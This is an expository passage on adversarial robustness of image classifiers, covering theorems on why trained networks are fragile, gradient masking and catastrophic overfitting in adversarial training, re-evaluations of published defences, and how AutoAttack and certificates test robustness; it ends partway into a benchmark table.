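1. At a stationary point, each hidden unit's weight vector is a weighted sum of the training inputs that activate it or lie exactly at its threshold. In a unit with a positive output weight, positive examples have positive coefficients and negative examples have negative ones. In a unit with a negative output weight, the signs are reversed.
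2. Move a positive example in the direction −Σyᵢxᵢ. Because the inputs are nearly orthogonal, this cannot raise the weighted sum in any unit with a positive output weight, and cannot lower it in any unit with a negative one.
3. Some units with negative output weights may be inactive at first. The first part of the move brings them to their thresholds, and the rest increases their total output until the network's score falls from 1 to −1 or below.

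For m training points in d dimensions, the perturbation is at most a constant times √(d/m) in size if each class has a fixed share of the data. This bound is constant when m is proportional to d and the dot products between inputs stay bounded. For about √d random points on a sphere of radius √d, the bound is roughly d^(1/4), ignoring logarithms. When d = 10,000, d^(1/4) is 10, while a robust network can withstand perturbations on the scale of √d, which is 100.

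The theorem requires m to be at most (d + 1)/(3(p + 1)), where p is the largest absolute dot product between two training inputs. With 784 features, this allows at most 261 points, even if they are orthogonal. The example above exceeds the limit because it has as many points as features. A corollary allows larger datasets if the points that score exactly 1 or −1 meet the condition, but it guarantees small perturbations only for those points.

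Experiments suggest that the effect is broader. The paper's experiments used networks trained on up to d^1.5 random points with d features, where d ranged from 100 to 1,000. Moving the points along a single direction, by a distance much smaller than √d, changed the network's label for every point whose score was close to the smallest. These points made up at least 92% of the training set. Varying the width from 100 to 8,000 units made almost no difference. However, the labels were random, so the networks could only memorise them, whereas a network trained on real images can learn patterns that generalise.

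*The Double-Edged Sword of Implicit Bias* extends the theorem to test inputs. It assumes that the data form k clusters whose centres μ₁ to μₖ have norm √d and are nearly orthogonal, and that all points in a cluster have the same label. Because the training points lie around these centres, each unit's weights become roughly a weighted sum of the centres. *Feature Averaging* reaches the same conclusion by analysing gradient descent directly, and argues that this averaging of centres is a key cause of fragility in deep networks.

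A robust network can give each cluster its own unit, with a bias low enough to keep the unit inactive on other clusters. Changing the predicted label then takes a perturbation larger than √d/8 for nearly every test input. If each class has a fixed share of the clusters, a multiple of Σyⱼμⱼ with size at most a constant times √(d/k) is enough to change the trained network's prediction. Although the trained network is nonlinear, it is fragile at the same scale as the linear classifier with weights Σyⱼμⱼ/d, where moving an input against the weights changes the output through all k clusters at once.

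If the clusters are tight, a classifier that copies the label of the nearest training example withstands perturbations proportional to √d, so the data alone do not explain this fragility. Adding hidden units to the network does not remove it, since the theorem holds at any width.

These results limit premise 3 more than the random-network theorems do, because an attacker can compute the successful direction from the data without seeing the network. They do not refute premise 2, since a fixed direction can succeed without being the best one for each input.

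The assumptions are far from practice. The theorems cover only networks with one hidden layer, in the limit of very long training, and require few clusters compared with the number of features. Even with orthogonal centres and noise of only 1/√d per feature, the condition in *The Double-Edged Sword of Implicit Bias* allows at most 2 clusters with 784 features and 309 with 150,528. With noise of 1 per feature, it allows none for either number of features.

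Perpendicular clusters alone are not enough to make gradient training produce a fragile network. *On the Rate of Convergence of GD in Non-linear Neural Networks* (2026) cites a theorem that training produces a robust network on such data, from *Gradient flow provably learns robust classifiers for orthonormal GMMs*. GMMs are Gaussian mixture models, the same kind of clustered data, and "orthonormal" means that the cluster centres are perpendicular and have length 1.

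## How curved loss surfaces mislead gradient attacks

Random networks with enough features and units are almost linear near a typical input, so one gradient step is usually enough to fool them. Training can destroy this near-linearity. A trained network's gradients may shrink to zero, or point away from the nearest adversarial example, while its decision boundary hardly moves. This is called gradient masking. *Practical Black-Box Attacks against Machine Learning* (2016) applied the term to a category of defences. *Gradient Masking Causes CLEVER to Overestimate Adversarial Perturbation Size* (2018) lists several forms: the gradients may be too small, too noisy or wrongly directed, or the loss may curve in a way that makes them hard to follow. It adds that a defender can cause masking without intending to or knowing about it. Attacks that follow the masked gradients fail, so the measured robust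 accuracy is too high.

### Gradients that vanish and gradients that mislead

Many classifiers turn the score into a probability with a logistic output unit, whose S-shaped curve is almost flat at both ends. Suppose training multiplies the output weights and the constant of the two-unit network |x₁ − x₂| − 0.5 by 2,000. Every label stays the same, but the score at (1, 0) rises from 0.5 to 1,000. The loss gradient there contains the factor σ(−1,000), about 10⁻⁴³⁴, which standard double-precision arithmetic rounds to zero. FGSM uses the sign of the gradient, so it leaves the input unchanged, and PGD started from the same point never moves. The network therefore appears robust to both attacks, but the perturbation (−0.3, 0.3), which is within a max-norm budget of 0.3, changes the label by moving the input to (0.7, 0.3), where the score is negative.

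*Busting the Paper Ballot* (2025) reports zero gradients in attacks on two networks trained on voting data, and traces them to the limits of floating-point arithmetic. The networks often gave one class a probability of exactly 1 and the other exactly 0. A modified loss function restored useful gradients.

Bent gradients are harder to repair. With one feature, consider the score

h(x) = x − 3max(0, x − 0.9) + 3max(0, x − 1.1).

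A nonlinear classifier with one input can have its only decision boundary at 0, like the linear classifier f(x) = x, but have a slope of −2 instead of 1 between 0.9 and 1.1. An attacker who starts at x = 1 with a budget of 1.2 could change the label by moving left. But at x = 1 the score falls to the right, so FGSM moves to 2.2, where the score is 1.6, up from 0.7. PGD with small steps also moves right and gets stuck near 1.1, a local minimum where the score is 0.5. If PGD instead starts from a random point within the budget, it succeeds only when that point is below 0.9, about 46% of the time.

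The gradient of a linear classifier cannot mislead an attacker in this way, because it is perpendicular to the decision boundary at every input. The direction that lowers the score fastest nearby is therefore also the shortest route to the boundary. Multiplying the weights by 2,000 could still make the loss gradient round to zero, but the attacker can recover the direction from the weights or by differentiating the score instead of the loss. Differentiating the score also works on the rescaled two-unit network, but not on h, because the score itself slopes the wrong way.

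### How far the boundary moves

If training masks a network's gradients without moving its boundary much, perturbations computed on another model should still work. *Practical Black-Box Attacks against Machine Learning* tested a network trained on adversarial examples with perturbations of size 0.15. At an attack size of 0.3, perturbations computed on the network itself succeeded 10.12% of the time, compared with 38.54% for those computed on a surrogate model. An attacker with full access to the network could use the surrogate's perturbations too, so the lower rate reflects a failure to find perturbations that work. Training with perturbations of size 0.3 made the transferred attack ineffective, so adversarial training does not always leave this weakness.

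Tramèr and colleagues' measurements on MNIST show that adversarial training moved the decision boundary only slightly. The attack directions were computed on an undefended network, whose own boundary was 1.64 away on average along those directions. Adversarially training a second network widened the gap between the two networks' boundaries from 0.32 to 0.63. The second network's boundary was therefore at most 2.27 away on average, well within the attack's perturbation size of 5.

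Tramèr and colleagues conclude that adversarial training leaves the boundary in roughly the same place and mainly damages the gradients. Their measurement supports the first claim better than the second, because they measured distances, not the quality of the trained network's gradients. The boundary may also have moved outwards somewhat. An average distance of 2.27 would be 38% more than 1.64, which could matter to an attacker with a budget of 2. A perturbation of size 5 is large for MNIST, at a root-mean-square change of about 0.18 per pixel.

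### Training that weakens its own attack

One-step adversarial training can encourage masking. At each training step, the network learns from perturbations computed with its own gradients, so it can reduce the training loss either by classifying every input within the budget correctly or by changing its gradients so that the one-step attack finds only harmless perturbations. Tramèr, Kurakin and colleagues (2017), in *Ensemble Adversarial Training*, call the second outcome a degenerate minimum. It cannot occur with a linear classifier, because FGSM always finds the worst-case perturbation for such a model.

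Inception v3, a large image network, showed signs of this outcome after one-step adversarial training on ImageNet. A one-step attack produced 19% of the loss that an iterative attack produced on the ordinary model, but only 7% on the adversarially trained one. The average cosine between the one-step and iterative perturbations fell from 0.13 to 0.02. The average gradient length rose from 0.10 to 0.17, so curvature is a better explanation than a flat loss surface.

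Transferred attacks confirmed the problem. The table gives error rates under a one-step attack with a max-norm budget of 16/256.

| Target network | Attack computed on the target | Most successful transferred attack |
|---|---|---|
| Inception v3, ordinary training | 69.6% | 43.8% |
| Inception v3, one-step adversarial training | 26.6% | 36.3% |
| Inception ResNet v2, ordinary training | 50.7% | 38.0% |
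| Inception ResNet v2, one-step adversarial training | 21.4% | 31.0% |

The direct attack caused the most errors in the ordinary networks, but the adversarially trained networks made more errors on perturbations transferred from another network than on the direct attack. They still made fewer errors on transferred attacks than the ordinary networks did, so part of the improvement may be real.

Adversarial training had made the network more resistant to the attack, but it had also weakened the perturbations computed on that network, even against other models. Perturbations computed on the adversarially trained Inception v3 gave an undefended Inception v4 an error rate of 31.1%, compared with 39.2% for perturbations computed on the ordinary Inception v3. *Ensemble Adversarial Training* proposes adding perturbations computed on other, fixed networks to the training data, because training cannot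 weaken them.

### Catastrophic overfitting

Masking can also appear suddenly during training. In *Fast is better than free*, Wong, Rice and Kolter (2020) tried to reduce the computation needed for adversarial training by replacing PGD with FGSM. They called it catastrophic overfitting when accuracy under PGD fell to zero within a couple of epochs (passes through the training data) while the network continued to resist FGSM. The table shows their results on CIFAR-10 with a max-norm budget of 8/255, evaluated using PGD with 50 steps and 10 random starts.

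| Training attack | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under PGD |
|---|---|---|
| FGSM from the original image, step 8/255 | 85.18% | 0.00% |
| FGSM from a random start, step 8/255 | 85.32% | 44.01% |
| FGSM from a random start, step 10/255 | 83.81% | 46.06% |
| FGSM from a random start, step 16/255 | 86.05% | 0.00% |
| PGD with 7 steps | 82.46% | 50.69% |

The two networks with no robustness have clean accuracies as high as the others, so clean accuracy can't be used to detect the problem. Stopping training before the collapse made both partly robust, with accuracies under PGD of 38.86% and 40.38%, but reduced clean accuracy to about 71%.

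One-step training can also produce real robustness. Wong and colleagues used exact verification to measure how many MNIST images small networks provably classify correctly under every perturbation within the budget. At a budget of 0.1, the figure was 96.8% for a network trained with FGSM from random starts and 96.7% for one trained with PGD. Masked gradients cannot inflate these figures because the verification doesn't depend on a gradient search.

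#### Measuring the change in the gradient

Andriushchenko and Flammarion (2020), in *Understanding and Improving Fast Adversarial Training*, linked the collapse to a loss of local linearity. Their measure, gradient alignment, compares the loss gradient at an image with the gradient at a random point within the budget:

average of cos(∇L(x), ∇L(x + η)),

where each feature of η is drawn uniformly from −ε to ε. For a linear classifier with two classes, the alignment is exactly 1 because both gradients are parallel to w. It is about 0 when the two gradients are nearly perpendicular.

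They trained a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 using FGSM with a budget of 8/255. Around epoch 23, three things changed together:

- Accuracy under PGD fell from 40.1% to 0.0%.
- Accuracy under FGSM rose from 43.5% to 86.7%.
- Gradient alignment fell from 0.95 to 0.05.

Before the collapse, the average loss under PGD was at most 5% higher than under FGSM, so FGSM approximated the stronger attack well. When robustness then disappeared, an evaluator who used only FGSM would have concluded that it had doubled.

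The high alignment before the collapse is consistent with what Andriushchenko and Flammarion prove about random networks. In a random network with one convolutional layer and many filters and image patches, alignment is at least 0.5 for any perturbation budget and close to 1 for small budgets. Their ResNet-18 had an alignment of 0.85 at the start of training. FGSM therefore works well at first, and the curvature that makes it fail develops during training.

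A much smaller network, with one convolutional layer of four filters, shows how this can happen. It also collapsed, at a budget of 10/255. One filter had become an edge detector that strongly amplified pixel noise. Most of this filter's ReLU units were inactive on a clean image, but slight noise activated nearly half of them. Suppose that 20 of 1,000 equally weighted units are active at the image, 500 are active at the noisy version, and 10 are active at both. If this filter dominates the gradient, the alignment is 10/√(20 × 500) = 0.1. Setting the filter's weights to zero raised the measured alignment from 0.08 to 0.71. Andriushchenko and Flammarion could not identify particular filters responsible for the collapse in deep networks.

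#### Why a random start helps

Wong and colleagues suggested that random starts help by making the training perturbations more varied. FGSM from the original image changes every pixel by the full budget, so the network never learns from smaller changes. Andriushchenko and Flammarion tested this by training with PGD but forcing every pixel to change by the full budget, up or down. The network was 50.64% accurate under attack, compared with 50.48% for ordinary PGD training, so varied perturbation sizes were not necessary.

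"Understanding and Improving Fast Adversarial Training" argues that a random start helps by shortening the perturbation, which keeps it where the tangent plane approximates the loss accurately. A random start followed by a step of 10/255 and clipping to the budget gives a perturbation about as long as an FGSM step of 7/255. Training with the 7/255 step and no random start gave 45.35% accuracy, close to the 45.60% with random starts. The full 8/255 step gave 36.35%, even with early stopping. Random starts also stopped working at larger budgets, with accuracy falling to 0% at a budget of 10/255.

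GradAlign adds a penalty to the training loss that grows as gradient alignment falls. It prevented the collapse on CIFAR-10 at every perturbation budget tested, up to 32/255, but training took about three times as long as with FGSM alone. Because the penalty directly encourages local linearity, its success suggests that curvature is probably part of the cause of the collapse and not just a symptom.

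However, low alignment does not prove that a network is fragile. *Geometry Is Not Robustness* (2026) measured alignment at the first step of a PGD attack on two adversarially trained networks. The average was 0.758 for the network trained with a budget of 0.1 and 0.198 for the one trained with 0.2. The paper concludes that strong robustness does not require consistently high alignment. Low alignment is a reason to distrust a one-step attack, but it doesn't show whether a better attack would succeed.

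### Recent explanations of the collapse

Curvature explains why FGSM fails after the collapse, but not why training produces so much curvature so quickly. Several studies from 2025 and 2026 try to explain this.

Mehouachi and Jabari (2025), in *Catastrophic Overfitting, Entropy Gap and Participation Ratio*, attribute catastrophic overfitting to gradients concentrated in a few features. They estimate how many features matter by (‖g‖₁/‖g‖₂)², where g is the gradient. If 100 of the 3,072 features in a CIFAR-10 image have gradients of equal size and the rest have almost none, the estimate is about 100. FGSM still changes all 3,072 features by the full budget, so most of its perturbation is in directions about which the gradient contains almost no information, and the cosine between the perturbation and the gradient is only √(100/3,072) ≈ 0.18.

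In support, Mehouachi and Jabari report that training collapsed with a max-norm budget of 8/255 but not with a 2-norm budget of 32/255. However, the max-norm perturbation is about 14 times as long in the 2-norm, so the two perturbations differ in length as well as shape. They also tried norms between the two and found that those closer to the 2-norm prevented the collapse but somewhat reduced robustness. These norms also shorten the perturbation, and Andriushchenko and Flammarion had already found that shortening it helps.

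Teymourian, Moslemi and colleagues (2026), in *SORA*, focus on the fixed step size. They took a collapsed network trained at 8/255 and attacked it with FGSM steps of different sizes. Accuracy dropped sharply at 2/255 but was high at 6/255. This could not happen in a two-class linear classifier, where a longer step in the FGSM direction is never less effective. They argue that the network has learned to classify the points that the training attack reaches, while the decision boundary curves around the image and leaves misclassified inputs between the image and those points. They call this epsilon overfitting.

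This suggests varying the step size during training. The SORA method does this according to the curvature it measures, comparing the gradient used to make the perturbation with the gradient at the perturbed image. One-step training already computes almost everything needed for both gradients, so the comparison adds negligible computation. In one run, the cosine between these gradients started to fall at about batch 3,775, about 50 batches before the accuracies under FGSM and PGD visibly separated.

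*Unveiling the Backdoor Mechanism Hidden Behind Catastrophic Overfitting in Fast Adversarial Training* (Zhao, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compares the collapse to a backdoor, a hidden pattern that makes a network predict a particular label. On their account, FGSM perturbations come to contain a pattern that identifies the true class, and the network learns to use it. With a perturbation budget of 16/255 on CIFAR-10, their final network correctly classified 80.80% of clean images and 76.62% of FGSM examples, but none of the PGD examples. They then added a training term that pushed each perturbation away from the average for its class. With this term, the collapse disappeared, and the final network correctly classified 33.99% of 10-step PGD examples.

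The experiment supports a role for shared patterns, but the extra term may also have changed the curvature. Zhao and colleagues also found that the perturbations for different classes largely overlapped after the collapse, so any class-specific pattern must be a small part of each perturbation. *Identifying and Understanding Cross-Class Features in Adversarial Training* (2025) reports that the collapse also coincides with the loss of nearly all the features that the network had used for more than one class.

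In *Catastrophic Overfitting is Weight Drift the Training Loss Cannot See*, Pan (2026) describes a ResNet-18 trained with FGSM at 8/255 whose accuracy under 10-step PGD fell from 45% to 0.5% in a single epoch. In a repeat run with frequent checkpoints, the main drop took about 75 batches, while a running average of the weights kept an accuracy of 44–46% throughout. Along a straight line from the averaged weights to the collapsed ones, the training loss changed by at most 7.5%, but accuracy under PGD fell by 69–77% of its starting value. The training loss therefore gave almost no signal that would push the weights back.

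This helps explain why training does not undo the collapse, but not what starts it. Pan proposes resetting the weights to their running average whenever accuracy under PGD drops. This prevented the collapse in every run of a specially designed training method, but failed with plain FGSM training, where the average eventually drifts too. Pan attributes that failure to a persistent bias in the drift. *Ensemble Adversarial Training* describes an incentive to weaken the training attack, which could be one source of such a bias.

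Pan's measurements also show that adding a few more gradient steps to an attack may not reveal masking. After the collapse, the network's measured accuracy was as high as 86% under an attack with three steps of 2/255, but a ten-step attack defeated it. Three such steps move each pixel at most 6/255 from its starting point, and Teymourian and colleagues' collapsed network also looked robust to FGSM at that distance.

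### Nine published defences

Defences designed to resist iterative attacks can mask gradients too. In *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018) re-examined nine defences accepted at ICLR 2018, a machine learning conference. All nine were claimed to withstand attackers with full access to the model, but none had a mathematical guarantee. Seven relied on masked gradients, and new attacks defeated six of these completely and one partly, within the limits that each original paper had set for the attacker.

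The table compares the original papers' results with those of the new attacks, for defences where both are available.

| Defence | Dataset | Accuracy in the original tests | Accuracy under the new attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thermometer encoding | CIFAR-10 | 50% | 0% |
| Thermometer encoding with adversarial training | CIFAR-10 | 80% | 30% |
| Image transformations | ImageNet | Over 60% | 0% |
| Random resizing and padding | ImageNet | 32.8% | 0% |
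| PixelDefend, which cleans images with a generative model | CIFAR-10 | 46% | 9% |

The new attacks also reduced accuracy to 0% for a defence that randomly switches off hidden units and to 5% for a method that detects adversarial examples. They succeeded only partially against Defense-GAN, another image-cleaning method, which kept 55% accuracy on MNIST.

Athalye and colleagues matched each attack to the way the defence hid its gradients. Against defences that used randomness, they averaged the gradient over many random choices, because a gradient computed for one choice may be wrong for the next. The random defence that switches off hidden units had originally been tested only against a one-step attack. When a defence included a step with no useful derivative, they ran the network forwards as usual but replaced that step with a smooth approximation when computing the gradient. Guo and colleagues'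 linear backpropagation uses a similar idea, ignoring some ReLUs when computing the gradient.

The designers of thermometer encoding accepted the linear explanation of adversarial examples and wanted to make networks less linear. The encoding turns each pixel value into a row of ones and zeros, so 0.66 becomes 1111110000 with ten levels. Small changes to a pixel usually leave the row unchanged, so the gradient is zero almost everywhere. But changing each pixel by 0.031 can still move many of them to a different level, and the network can be sensitive to the combined effect. By contrast, thresholding in the Bernoulli model of Schmidt and colleagues provably removes every allowed change. A zero gradient therefore does not show whether a defence has removed the adversarial examples or only hidden them from gradient attacks.

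Combining the encoding with adversarial training was less effective than ordinary PGD adversarial training, one of the two defences that did not rely on masking. Under the new attack, the combined defence kept 30% accuracy, while PGD training alone kept 47% at the same budget. Athalye and colleagues attribute this to the weak attack used in training the combined defence, which had not prepared the network for a stronger one. The original tests already contained a warning sign, because adversarial examples transferred from another model had reduced accuracy to 67%, while the direct attack had reduced it only to 80%.

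## How to test the robustness of a deep network

A successful attack proves that a network is not robust at one input. Anyone can verify the result by checking that the perturbation is within the budget and that the network mislabels the perturbed input. How the attacker found the perturbation doesn't matter, so one computed on a linear surrogate counts as much as one from a long search. A failed attack shows only that one search found nothing. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (Carlini, Athalye and colleagues, 2019) therefore calls robustness a negative goal, because a defence is effective only if no attack succeeds against it.

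For a two-class linear classifier, one failed FGSM attack can be enough to show that no perturbation within a max-norm budget changes the prediction, because the algebra guarantees that no other allowed perturbation does more damage. A network has no such guarantee. With 784 pixels, the allowed perturbations form a box with 2⁷⁸⁴ corners, or about 10²³⁶, and FGSM tries only one of them, while the worst perturbation may be at any other corner or inside the box. An attack from a linear surrogate also tries a single perturbation, chosen without using the network. Both attacks leave almost the whole box untested, which is how a ResNet-18 could be 86.7% accurate under FGSM and 0% accurate under PGD. Carlini and colleagues point out that FGSM was meant to demonstrate the linearity of networks, not to measure their robustness.

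### What each difference from a linear model requires

Because a network's gradient changes as the input moves, the attacker has to recompute it many times. "On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness" (Carlini et al., 2019) reports that on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, with a max-norm budget of 8/255, gradient attacks generally converge within 100 to 1,000 steps, though some cases have needed a million. It suggests doubling the number of steps to see whether accuracy falls, which would mean the attack had not converged.

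The attacker also needs several starting points, because a search can get stuck. In the one-feature example from the previous section, PGD from a random start succeeded about 46% of the time. Ten independent starts would all fail only 0.2% of the time.

An attack's step size, number of steps and number of restarts can determine how robust a network appears. *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (2020) re-tested an ensemble of CIFAR-10 networks with a reported accuracy of 48% at a max-norm budget of 0.01. Tripling the step size reduced the accuracy to 26%. Taking 50 steps reduced it to 20%, taking 250 steps to 10%, and running the attack three times per image to 7%. A second attack, which starts from a distant misclassified image and moves back towards the original, reduced it to 5%. Repeating that attack on the remaining images reduced it to 0%.

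Saturated outputs, which can make the loss gradient round to zero, are a reason to try more than one loss. With several classes, the usual loss is cross-entropy, which first converts the class scores into probabilities. Croce and Hein (2020), in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, propose the difference of logits ratio (DLR) loss instead:

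−(score of the true class − highest other score) / (highest score − third-highest score).

The DLR loss is −0.6 if the true class scores 10 and the others score 4 and 0, and it stays the same if all three scores are multiplied by 100, so scaling the outputs cannot make its gradient vanish. One CIFAR-10 network with a clean accuracy of 81.30% kept 79.67% accuracy under an attack on the cross-entropy loss, but only 44.50% under an attack on the DLR loss. Dividing the network's scores by a constant also made an ordinary PGD attack much more effective, so saturation explains much of the difference. Vision transformers also convert scores to probabilities inside every attention block, and *Towards Understanding and Improving Adversarial Robustness of Vision Transformers* reports that rounding errors there can mask gradients.

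A network with several classes has several decision boundaries near each input, and an untargeted attack, which accepts any wrong class, may push the input toward a distant boundary. Croce and Hein compared untargeted attacks with targeted attacks that tried nine wrong classes in turn. On CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and ImageNet, the targeted attacks gave a lower accuracy in 35 of the 36 comparisons that used the DLR loss. One network's accuracy was 48.41% under the untargeted attack and 35.93% under the targeted one. Part of the difference may come from the extra runs, since the untargeted attack had only five restarts.

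Masked gradients can make all of these attacks fail, so testers also need attacks that do not use the target's gradients. Gradient-free attacks use only the network's outputs and can take more than 100,000 queries. Transfer attacks are built on a surrogate model, and Carlini and colleagues recommend one as similar to the target as possible, such as the same network without its defence. A linear model is a poor surrogate, since attacks built on it fool networks anywhere from almost never to about half the time.

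On the public leaderboard RobustBench, a similar surrogate changed the conclusion about one entry, which adds a block based on differential equations to an existing robust network. Under AutoAttack, the original network is 66.58% accurate and the modified one 71.28%, an apparent gain of almost five points. Adding perturbations computed on the original network reduces the modified network's accuracy to 64.20%, below the original's.

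Finally, a test has to suit the defence, because every standard attack relies on an assumption about how the classifier produces its answer. *Dummy-Aware Weighted Attack (DAWA)* (Yu, Feng and colleagues, 2026) examines a defence that gives each real class a "dummy" partner. Training steers adversarial examples into the dummy class, and the classifier then converts the dummy label back to the real one.

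Suppose the true class scores 3, its dummy 1 and the best other real class 0. An attack that lowers the true class to 1.5 and raises the dummy to 2 counts as a success under an ordinary loss, but the classifier still gives the right answer because the dummy stands for the true class. To change the answer, the attacker must raise another real class above both. Yu and colleagues built a loss for this purpose. On CIFAR-10 with a budget of 8/255, the measured accuracy of a leading dummy-class defence was 58.61% under AutoAttack and 29.52% under an attack using their loss.

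### The AutoAttack ensemble

AutoAttack, which Croce and Hein introduced in 2020, combines four attacks and leaves the tester no settings to tune.

| Attack | How it searches | Weakness it helps to expose |
|---|---|---|
| APGD on cross-entropy | 100 gradient steps towards any wrong class | Robustness that depends on a badly chosen step size |
| Targeted APGD on the DLR loss | 100 gradient steps towards each of nine wrong classes | Saturated outputs and overlooked boundaries |
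| Targeted FAB | Gradients of the class scores, looking for the smallest perturbation that works | Failures specific to attacks that maximise a loss |
| Square Attack | Random changes, using up to 5,000 queries and no gradients | Masked gradients |

APGD (Auto-PGD) is a version of PGD that adjusts its own step size. It starts with steps of twice the budget to explore the whole allowed region, and checks its progress at set intervals. It halves the step size and returns to the best point found so far if fewer than three-quarters of the recent steps raised the loss, or if the best loss has stopped improving at the current step size.

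An image counts as robust only if all four attacks fail on it. Melamed and colleagues count 9,727 forward and backward passes per image for a full run, whereas FGSM uses one of each to compute its perturbation.

Croce and Hein ran AutoAttack on 49 published models without random components. For 48 of them, robust accuracy was lower than the original papers had reported, by more than 10 percentage points for 13 models and more than 30 for eight. None of AutoAttack's four attacks would have been enough alone. On the model where it did worst, APGD on cross-entropy left accuracy 89 points higher than the best single attack did. The largest such gap was about 70 points for Square Attack, 59 for FAB and less than 12 for targeted APGD on the DLR loss, which was the most dependable.

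AutoAttack is still only a minimum test, as Croce and Hein themselves say. It tries just nine wrong classes, which is why MALT could find a few adversarial examples that AutoAttack missed. Because its losses are fixed, it also cannot adapt to a new kind of output, such as the dummy classes.

### One network, attack by attack

Croce and Hein tested a CIFAR-10 network with k-winners-take-all layers, which keep only their largest outputs and set the rest to zero. A small change to the input can change which units win, so the network's output can jump in ways that the gradient does not predict. The paper that introduced the network reported 52.4% accuracy under attack. The table shows the network's accuracy as the four attacks in AutoAttack are added one at a time, with a max-norm budget of 0.031.

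| Attack added | Accuracy under this attack alone | Accuracy under all attacks so far |
|---|---|---|
| None | 79.28% | 79.28% |
| Targeted FAB | 79.28% | 79.28% |
| APGD on cross-entropy | 39.99% | 39.99% |
| Targeted APGD on the DLR loss | 32.34% | At most 32.34% |
| Square Attack | 20.44% | 18.50% |

FAB found no adversarial examples, so a tester who used only FAB would have reported perfect resistance. Square Attack, which uses no gradients, was the most effective of the four. It left 2,044 of the 10,000 test images correctly classified, but the gradient attacks caused errors on 194 of those, leaving 1,850. This is why Carlini and colleagues recommend counting the worst result for each image instead of reporting the accuracy under the strongest single attack.

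RobustBench now lists a robust accuracy of 7.40% for the same network, after more restarts of Square Attack and APGD, so even 18.50% was too high. It also cites an evaluation tailored to the defence, in which a different k-winners network had a robust accuracy of 0.16%. The first network's true robust accuracy is therefore between 0% and 7.40%.

### Warning signs of a weak test

Some results are possible only if an attack has failed to find perturbations that exist. Carlini and colleagues recommend checking for several of them.

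If a one-step attack fools more images than an iterative attack with the same perturbation budget, the iterative search went wrong, because an iterative attack can reach every point that a one-step attack can. On a two-class linear classifier, the two attacks should fool the same number of images.

If a transfer or gradient-free attack succeeds more often than a direct gradient attack, that suggests the network's gradients are masked. The comparison should cover individual images as well as averages, because a gradient attack can have the higher overall success rate and still fail on many images where a transfer attack succeeds.

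Accuracy should also fall, or at least not rise, as the budget grows. The collapsed networks that resisted an FGSM step of 6/255 but not one of 2/255 fail this check. With an unlimited budget, accuracy should reach zero, because the attacker can replace the image with one from another class. Even a max-norm budget of 0.5, with pixels ranging from 0 to 1, lets an attacker turn every image into the same uniform grey. A deterministic classifier gives that grey image a single label, so with ten equally common classes its robust accuracy cannot exceed 10%, and a higher measured accuracy means the attack is too weak.

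Testers sometimes exclude the attacks that would reveal a defence's weakness. *Cutting through buggy adversarial example defenses* (2024) broke a defence called Sabre by correcting one line of its code. Sabre's designers had said that gradient-free attacks were outside their threat model and that attacks designed against Sabre were outside the scope of their paper. The first exclusion is hard to defend, since an attacker who can compute a network's gradients can also read its outputs, which are all a gradient-free attack needs.

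Passing every check on Carlini and colleagues' list does not show that a defence is robust. They warn that some completely ineffective defences probably pass every check and that some of the strongest defences fail at least one.

### What certificates add

A certificate is a proof that no perturbation below a stated size changes the label of a given input. A successful attack gives an upper bound on the input's distance to the decision boundary, and a certificate gives a lower bound.

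For a linear classifier, the two limits are equal. In the earlier example with weights (2, −1), no perturbation with a 2-norm below 0.224 can change the label at (1, 1), and the best attack reaches the boundary at that distance.

For a network, a simple certificate uses a Lipschitz constant, a number L such that moving the input a distance r changes the score by at most Lr. Suppose the network has one hidden layer of ReLU units with weight matrix W and output weights a. The bound takes three steps:

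1. Multiplying by W stretches a change in the input by at most ‖W‖, the largest singular value of W.
2. A ReLU never increases the difference between two numbers, so the hidden layer's outputs change by no more than its weighted sums do.
3. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, the output weights multiply the change by at most ‖a‖₂.

The score f(x) changes by at most L = ‖a‖₂‖W‖ per unit of distance, so the label cannot change within a distance of |f(x)|/L. In the two-unit network |x₁ − x₂| − 0.5, the rows of W are (1, −1) and (−1, 1), so ‖W‖ = 2. The output weights are both 1, so ‖a‖₂ = 1.414 and L = 2.828. At (1, 0), where the score is 0.5, the certified distance is 0.5/2.828 = 0.177.

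The perturbation (−0.3, 0.4) has a 2-norm of 0.5 and changes the label at this input, so the distance to the boundary is between 0.177 and 0.5. The true distance is 0.354. The certified distance of 0.177 is half of that because the bound allows both hidden units to be active at once, whereas at most one is active at any input. Such losses multiply in deeper networks. If the bound lost a factor of 2 at each of ten layers, the certified distance would be about a thousand times too small. A small certified distance therefore does not show that a network is fragile.

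Networks trained for certification can have much tighter bounds. Croce and Hein describe an MNIST model with a certified robust accuracy of 93.32% at a max-norm budget of 0.3. Its accuracy under AutoAttack was 93.96%, so the true figure is between these two, and only 64 of the 10,000 test images are undecided. This model also shows one of the warning signs, because Square Attack, which uses no gradients, was more effective than any of the gradient attacks. But the certificate proves that the model's robustness is real, so this sign is a reason to test a network further and doesn't prove that it is fragile.

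On harder images, models with certified robustness are still much less accurate than the best models without certificates. One CIFAR-10 model on RobustBench has a certified robust accuracy of 32.24% at 8/255 and an accuracy of 32.64% under AutoAttack, so its true robust accuracy lies between these two close figures. But it classifies only 44.73% of clean images correctly, and the best models without certificates are more than twice as accurate, both on clean images and under attack. A certificate also covers only the images it was computed for, as Carlini and colleagues note.

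### Benchmarks and practice in 2025 and 2026

AutoAttack remains the usual test for image classifiers. *Neither Adversarial Training Nor Purification* (September 2026) described it as RobustBench's standard tool. In April 2026, the newest models on RobustBench's CIFAR lists were from 2024. The leading CIFAR-10 network, a WideResNet-94-16 trained with an extra 300 million synthetic images, was 93.68% accurate on clean images and 73.71% under attacks with perturbations of up to 8/255. An ordinary network on the same list scored 94.78% and 0%. On the CIFAR-100 list, the highest accuracy under attack was 42.66%.

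*Vision Transformers Beat WideResNets on Small Scale Datasets Adversarial Robustness* (Wu, Song and colleagues, 2025) later reported a vision transformer with robust accuracies of 74.97% on CIFAR-10 and 44.07% on CIFAR-100 at the same budget. The paper gives the CIFAR-10 improvement as 3.9 points, which implies a comparison with an earlier model at 71.07%. The lead over the WideResNet at 73.71% is only about 1.3 points.

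*VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) compared the clean accuracy of all 186 robust models on four RobustBench lists with that of ordinary networks of the same or a similar architecture. The robust accuracies were measured under AutoAttack.

| Dataset and budget | Models | Mean clean accuracy | Mean robust accuracy | Mean loss of clean accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
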